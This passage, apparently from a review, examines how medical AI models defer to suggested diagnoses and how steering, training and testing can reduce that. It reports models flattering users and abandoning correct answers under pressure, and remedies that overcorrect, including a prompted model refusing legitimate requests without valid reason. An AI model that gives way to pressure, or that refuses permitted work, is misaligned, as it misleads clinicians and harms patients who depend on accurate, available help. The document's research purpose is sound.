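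A model's medical knowledge also limits what steering can do. If a model cannot tell torsion from appendicitis, its activity will probably look much the same whether it accepts a correct letter or a wrong one, in which case no direction could separate the two.

### Steering assumptions and roles

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, instead steered a possible cause of agreement, the model's assumptions about what the user wants. They had models rate what each user wanted, such as validation or information, and found directions in the internal activity of two Llama models that predicted these ratings. Steering away from the assumption that users wanted validation made the models less flattering and more direct when they gave personal advice.

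Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on factual questions in which the user suggested an answer, and on questions containing false beliefs about cancer. Cheng and colleagues think this may be because steering cannot supply missing knowledge. Diagnosis also depends on knowledge the model may lack, so steering may help little there even though it works on personal advice.

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) reused directions that other researchers had extracted from models playing roles. On philosophical questions, steering towards a skeptic, a judge or a devil's advocate had on average 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy direction in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% in Qwen 3 32B.

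They also checked whether steering had made Qwen contradict everything. When steered towards the skeptic or the judge, it answered correctly on all 16 simple factual claims. Only eight of those claims were true, though, and a model that wrongly rejected 31% of true claims would still accept all eight about one time in twenty.

### Choosing how hard to push

The effect of a given α depends on the length of v and the size of the model's activity. Kelkar and colleagues used 2,000 for Gemma and 200 for Qwen, while Buchan mostly used 2. Developers therefore have to try a range of values for each model.

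Steering too strongly ruins the text. When Buchan raised α to 4, fewer than 68% of replies were usable, and one role direction made Qwen repeat the same phrase over and over. Quality can also drop before the text breaks down. Cheng and colleagues scored answers with a reward model and found that steering assumptions lowered the score by at most about 10% within their chosen range, while steering directly against sycophancy lowered it by more than 50% in the worst case.

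Some of the benefit may come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. Steering in random directions also reduced Qwen's preference for agreeing answers, and the three critical roles outperformed the random average by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations. A developer should therefore compare v with random directions of the same length.

Researchers should also test α on different cases from those used to choose it. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026), which tests ways to stop misleading features from affecting clinical classification, tuned its comparison methods on the test cases. This probably makes those methods look better than they would on new patients.

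The cases used to choose α for a diagnostic model must include correct suggestions. In Buchan's experiment, raising α from 1 to 2 reduced agreement on matters of taste from 33% to 9%, but also reduced agreement with true statements from 78% to 72%. A developer who tested only wrong suggestions would keep raising α until the text became incoherent.

### Steering on medical questions

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether steering stops a model from deferring to a suggested diagnosis. In the closest study, *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) asked two models about facts in 200 hospital records, such as which department had treated the patient. A simulated user then insisted on a wrong answer four times, with increasing pressure, and finally claimed that a doctor in the record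 had confirmed it.

Their method adds a gate, a small detector that reads the user's latest message and turns steering on only when it finds pressure or a false claim. They steered against both sycophancy and invented facts, and ran 600 conversations per model. Without steering, MedGemma-1.5-4B gave way in 570 of them. With steering, it held out longer in 551 and gave way sooner in 12. Gemma-3-12B held out longer in 487 and gave way sooner in 48. A model that held out longer may still have given way before the conversation ended.

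The gate opened on only about 2% to 4% of normal questions, and steering barely changed the meaning of the answers. But a gate that responds to pressure does so whether or not the person applying the pressure is right.

Tripathi and colleagues partly tested this by giving the models a wrong earlier answer and asking them to check the record again. In 100 such cases, MedGemma twice rejected information that was in the record, and Gemma never did. However, the user did not offer the right answer, and the models could find it in the record. A doctor who correctly insists on torsion might open the same gate, and the model could not settle the question by checking the record.

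Looking up a fact is also much easier than defending a diagnosis. In a smaller comparison on ten records, Claude Sonnet 5 kept every answer under pressure without steering, but it often changed its diagnosis when Manoranjan and colleagues simulated insistent patients. Those consultations would suit a test of steering because they include correct beliefs as well as wrong ones. Manoranjan and colleagues cite steering as a possible remedy but did not try it.

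Attempts to correct other medical errors by steering have mostly failed. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compares four ways of changing a model's internal activity in clinical triage, where the model has to recognise dangerous cases. Only one corrected more errors than it caused, and only at high strength. It corrected fewer than a quarter of the missed cases. Steering towards the concept of a hazard worked no better than steering towards a random concept.

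Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. None of 29 steering configurations improved the model's accuracy on 1,273 questions. Steering it along a general direction from wrong answers towards right ones lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Liu attributes this to heavy overlap between the signal of this error and the activity the model needs to answer the question.

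The same kind of signal was still slightly useful for predicting which answers were wrong. On new questions, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. To address deference, a developer might likewise use internal activity to flag doubtful answers for a doctor to check, without trying to change them.

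## Testing a corrected model before and during use

A developer who has prompted, trained or steered a model to defer less still has to find out whether it now makes better diagnoses. Counting the wrong suggestions it accepts is not enough, because the model may also have started to reject right ones. The developer, or a hospital that wants to buy the model, needs a test with several parts and has to keep measuring once doctors use the model with patients.

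### An acceptance test

The table lists the steps of the test in order, using the invented case of the twisted ovary. A real test would need hundreds of cases. The tester gives the model every version of each case before and after the remedy.

| Step | What the tester varies | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The letter says "torsion", says "appendicitis" or names no diagnosis | Deference, overcorrection and missing knowledge |
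| 2 | The wrong letter names appendicitis, an unrelated disease or an invented one | A model that rejects only absurd suggestions |
| 3 | The suggestion comes from a patient, a nurse or a GP, with a stated record of being right | A model that goes by titles and not by reliability |
| 4 | After the model answers, the user objects, argues for a wrong diagnosis or adds a real finding | Giving way without evidence, or ignoring evidence |
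| 5 | The diseases and wordings are ones the training did not include | A remedy that works only on familiar examples |
| 6 | Nothing, but the tester repeats steps 1 to 5 after every update | Changes that nobody announced |

The correct suggestions in step 1 serve the same purpose as the normal ECGs, or the cases with no second diagnosis to find, in some trials with doctors.

A close competitor to the correct diagnosis, such as appendicitis, is the hardest wrong suggestion to reject, but a model that rejects it may still accept less plausible ones. Of the seven open-weight models that Manoranjan and colleagues tested, four adopted an invented disease more often than a real but unrelated one. Invented diseases are also easy to score because no patient can have one, whereas a doctor needs to check that the real diseases are unrelated to the case. An emergency physician reviewed 350 of the cases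 and found seven in which the unrelated disease was closer to the case than the researchers had intended.

Averages can hide how a particular model treats different sources. In the experiment by Ping and colleagues, Mistral-Small-24B gave way to 13.1% of challenges from medical students but only 8.5% of those from physicians. Qwen3-235B gave way to 5.1% of physicians' challenges and 0.9% of laypeople's. To separate status from reliability, the tester can tell the model how often a source has been right, for example that a GP's letters were right for 85 of the last 100 similar patients, or for only 40. The model should accept more suggestions from the GP with the better record, and that record should influence it more than the GP's title does.

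#### Pressure, arguments and evidence

A model that never changes its answer would resist pressure from users but fail when a scan contradicts it. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) test both situations in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. The user challenges a correct first answer without offering new information, and responds to a wrong one with a reference note that supports the right answer. In the invented case, a model that had diagnosed appendicitis might receive an ultrasound report describing an enlarged ovary with no blood flow, and should switch to ovarian torsion.

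The tester should also vary who supplies the evidence. When Ma and colleagues presented the same note as the user's own claim, all four models corrected themselves less often on average. Gemma-3-4B's correction rate fell from 59.8% to 44.7%. Doctors and patients report many findings in their own words, so a diagnostic model has to handle both forms.

Wrong suggestions in a test need convincing arguments behind them. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) backed some wrong suggestions with a faulty solution written by another model. These suggestions lowered performance by 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for wrong suggestions presented in two other ways. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a way to produce such arguments for both sides. A model writes convincing but made-up support for a wrong answer if the first answer was right, and for the right answer if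 the first was wrong. The researchers then count changes in each direction separately. Because all the support is invented, this method measures how easily a model is persuaded, so testers still need cases with real findings.

#### New wordings and new versions

Even a small change in the wording of a challenge can undo much of a remedy's effect. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared several remedies on an old, small Llama 2 model. They first challenged its answers with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" and then with "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect".

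With one remedy, which adjusted the attention heads linked to sycophancy, accuracy was 30.7% after the usual challenge and 15.3% after the new one. With the researchers' own method, SMART, it was 51.6% and 38.9%. The new wording may simply have been harder to resist, but a developer who tested only the usual wording would have expected much higher accuracy.

Updates are a risk because a supplier can change a commercial model without telling its users. In 2023, Goh, Bunning and colleagues repeatedly gave ChatGPT the same chest pain case, and it kept recommending the emergency department (*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 2025). In May 2024, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead.

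Changing a model's settings can matter as much as replacing the model. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that steering against sycophancy also suppresses a model's correction of its own mistakes, and that the size of this effect depends on how much the model may write before it answers. The tester should therefore use the same limits on length and reasoning as the clinic will, and repeat the test when either limit changes.

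### When fewer wrong suggestions mean more errors

Suppose a model accepts 80% of right suggestions and 41% of wrong ones, the rates that van den Berge and colleagues measured in residents. A hypothetical correction lowers these rates to 65% and 20%. The model now accepts about half as many wrong suggestions and is better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, with d′ rising from about 1.07 to 1.23.

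Suppose also that 85% of suggestions are right. That figure is invented, but van den Berge and colleagues think that most suggestions in practice are right and that ignoring them would be unwarranted. Then 850 of every 1,000 cases come with a right suggestion and 150 with a wrong one.

errors prevented = 150 × (0.41 − 0.20) ≈ 32

errors caused = 850 × (0.80 − 0.65) ≈ 128

The remedy adds about 96 errors. It breaks even when the share of right suggestions, p, satisfies

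p × 0.15 = (1 − p) × 0.21

which gives p = 0.21 / 0.36, or 58%. The remedy reduces errors if fewer suggestions than that are right, and increases them if more are. A test with equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions would show an improvement, and the clinic would get a worse model.

The harm comes from the acceptance threshold, c. The remedy raised c from −0.31 to 0.23, further from the best value for suggestions this reliable, which is about −1.4. The next table shows the two changes separately.

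| | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 80% | 41% | 232 |
| After the remedy | 65% | 20% | 328 |
| New discrimination, old threshold | 82% | 38% | 209 |
| New discrimination, best threshold | 98% | 79% | 136 |
| Accepts every suggestion | 100% | 100% | 150 |

Accepting every suggestion would produce fewer errors than the model made before or after the remedy. Even at the best threshold, the model would make only 14 fewer errors per 1,000 cases than it would by accepting every suggestion. At this level of discrimination between correct and incorrect suggestions, it would be more useful for flagging doubtful suggestions for a doctor than for overruling them.

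These calculations assume that accepting or rejecting the suggestion decides whether the diagnosis is right, but a model that rejects a wrong suggestion may choose another wrong diagnosis. If only 70% of the newly rejected wrong suggestions led to the right diagnosis, the remedy would prevent 22 errors instead of 32, and would break even at 49%. The calculations also treat all errors as equally serious. The remedy could still be worth having at 85%, but only if accepting a wrong suggestion did more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

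The example also shows that a good test needs many right suggestions. When 85% of suggestions are right, a 3.7-point drop in the acceptance of right suggestions cancels the benefit of a 21-point drop in the acceptance of wrong ones. Detecting a 3.7-point drop from 80% would take about 1,950 right suggestions before the remedy and a different 1,950 after it. If the same cases were used both times, about 550 would be enough, provided the remedy led the model to switch from accepting to rejecting 6.7% of all the right suggestions and from rejecting to accepting 3%.

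### Overcorrection in trained and prompted models

Real remedies have caused this kind of loss. Beigi and colleagues took 1,000 cases in which a model had answered a question wrongly, and had the user suggest the right answer but admit to being unsure. The table compares how often models accepted the suggestion with how often they answered correctly when a question contained a false claim, averaged over three small models.

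| Remedy | Right answer despite a false claim | Accepts a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 7% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning to disagree with false claims | 22% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards right final answers | 32% | 45% |
| SMART, which also rewards useful reasoning steps | 47% | 72% |

Fine-tuning made the models better at rejecting false claims, but they then accepted little more than a third of the right suggestions. Beigi and colleagues do not report an acceptance rate for the models without any remedy, so the nearest comparison is the step-by-step prompt, which involved no training. SMART did best on both measures, so resisting wrong suggestions does not require rejecting right ones. But the questions were not about diagnosis, and every right suggestion used the same wording.

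Ma and colleagues found the loss harder to avoid. They trained four small models to keep correct answers under pressure, using four sets of questions on general facts and arithmetic. The training reduced unsupported answer changes in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, it also made the model less likely to accept at least one of the two forms of real evidence. On fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave way to pressure 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected itself 49 to 54 percentage points less often when shown evidence.

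Training for both skills at once did better, but still failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations. This may be because, as Ma and colleagues found, many of the same components inside the models contribute to both kinds of change, so weakening one kind tends to weaken the other.

Training a model against pressure may make it give way more often if it already resists pressure well, as happened with Qwen3-8B. Before training, Qwen3-8B abandoned an average of only 17% of its right answers under pressure, a far smaller share than the other three models. After training, it gave way more often on all four sets of questions.

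Prompts can overcorrect too. When Chen and colleagues added both of their hints to the requests for misleading drug letters, the share that Llama3-8B refused without giving the right reason rose from 2% to 66%. A tester has to read the reasons as well as count the refusals, because a model that refuses without giving the right reason may well refuse legitimate requests.

### From written cases to patients

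A model can pass all these tests and still not help patients. Medicine has long had the same problem. In *Interventions targeted at reducing diagnostic error*, Dave, Bui and colleagues (2022) searched for studies published from 2012 to 2019 and found 20 that had judged an intervention by objective results in patients, such as the accuracy of their diagnoses, their treatment, or illness and death.

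Eighteen of the 20 studies reported an improvement, a far better record than the debiasing trials. But only three of the 18 were randomised. Without randomisation, a hospital may credit a new procedure with a change that would have happened anyway. Unsuccessful projects are also less likely to be published. The three randomised trials, which provide the strongest evidence from patients, tested a technique, a technology and a structured change of process, not courses on bias. Dave and colleagues call for better trials of education in particular.

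Written cases make diagnosis easier partly because someone has already collected the findings. Manoranjan and colleagues acknowledge that their cases contain medical terms and details that few patients would offer. They also had to leave out patients who were under 12, unconscious or too impaired to describe their symptoms, which removed 16.2% of the exam cases. If every case in a test already includes the most useful finding, the test cannot show what happens when a suggestion has stopped the doctor from asking about it.

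A hospital can narrow the gap by first having the corrected model diagnose real patients without showing its answers to anyone treating them, then comparing those answers with the verified diagnoses.

### The doctor who uses the model

Once doctors see the model's answers, the outcome also depends on the doctors. Hospitals often rely on them to catch the model's mistakes, but AHRQ warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

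Doctors do change their minds after reading AI advice. Goh and colleagues showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman, and asked four questions about risk and treatment. The physicians could revise their answers after consulting GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. When asked what to do first, only 12% initially chose the right answer, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department.

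The physicians were clearly willing to change their first answers. But the AI's advice seems to have been mostly right, so the trial cannot show whether they weighed it or just accepted it. The trial also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, and a second look alone sometimes helps.

#### Wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

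Physicians with error-free advice got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, and those with flawed advice in 76.1%. The adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about 37 points. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Like the seminars on bias, the course did not prevent physicians' errors, but without an untrained group, the trial could not show whether it reduced them.

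A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have made the same mistake without it, since doctors and models find many of the same cases hard. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to measure how much of this agreement the suggestions caused. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the consultations without it, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the doctors could not see them.

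When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. Most of the agreement would probably have occurred even with the suggestion hidden, and chance could explain the remaining 17 percentage points. The assistant also helped doctors, who could give up to three diagnoses, to include a correct one. They did so in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

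Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and co-workers in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced readers. Less experienced doctors may also gain the most from a model's help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased output removed much of the benefit.

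#### Useful oversight and unnecessary distrust

Oversight sometimes works well. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical model from Google. Cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. They usually noticed these when they worked with the model, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. AMIE also corrected itself when the cardiologists asked about a hallucination. This self-correction is reassuring only if AMIE does not also withdraw true statements when questioned, which step 4 of the acceptance test would show.

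Doctors can also reject good advice. Medical Economics reports that in about 75% of studies, people distrusted and overrode algorithms even after learning that the algorithm was more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. A trial of doctors using a model therefore needs to include both right and wrong advice, and it can measure d′ and c for the doctors as well as for the model.

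### A guess that returns as confirmation

Some physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues used ChatGPT to check what they already believed. One said they believed a particular drug was unsuitable and asked whether this was correct. A surgeon might do the same by typing "probably appendicitis?" below the findings. If the model agrees because the surgeon suggested it, the surgeon may mistake the reply for a second opinion and become more certain without any new evidence.

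No published study seems to have followed the full loop, in which a doctor's diagnoses shape the AI's advice and that advice then influences the doctor, but experiments have shown both parts. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's list repeated all three of the doctor's diagnoses far more often when the AI had been given them. Several trials show that doctors follow a model's advice.

How informative a model's agreement is depends on how often it would also have agreed with a wrong guess. Suppose the surgeon is right half the time. If the model agreed with every guess, its agreement should leave the surgeon's confidence at 50%. If it accepts 80% of right guesses and 41% of wrong ones, its agreement should raise that confidence to 66%. After the hypothetical remedy, with rates of 65% and 20%, its agreement should raise it to 76%. So although the remedy caused many errors when the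 model's answer was final, it would make the model's agreement more informative to a doctor who still makes the decision.

To detect the loop, a hospital can record the following for each consultation:

- the doctor's diagnosis before seeing the model's answer
- every diagnosis in the prompt, and who suggested it
- the model's answer, and its answer to a hidden copy of the prompt with those diagnoses removed
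- the doctor's final diagnosis
- the model's version, instructions and settings
- the verified diagnosis, once surgery, a test or follow-up has settled it

The hidden copy, which leaves out the doctor's guess, serves the same purpose as the hidden suggestions in the Spanish experiment. Suppose doctors include their own guess in 1,000 prompts. The model agrees with 700 of the guesses, but its answers to the hidden copies match only 500. About 200 of the 700 apparent confirmations, or 29%, depend on the doctor having named the diagnosis. Running some hidden copies twice would show how many of these differences are due to chance.

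The hospital can then use the verified diagnoses to check whether those 200 confirmations were right less often than the others. But the verified cases are a biased sample, because surgeons are more likely to operate, and so verify the diagnosis, when they believe it. The hospital should also follow up a random sample of patients, including those it sent home.

The same records show how often each kind of suggestion is right, which had to be assumed in the acceptance test. If GPs' letters are right 85% of the time and patients' theories 40%, the hypothetical remedy would cause more errors on cases with a GP's letter and fewer on cases with a patient's theory. The hospital would then need a different threshold for each source.
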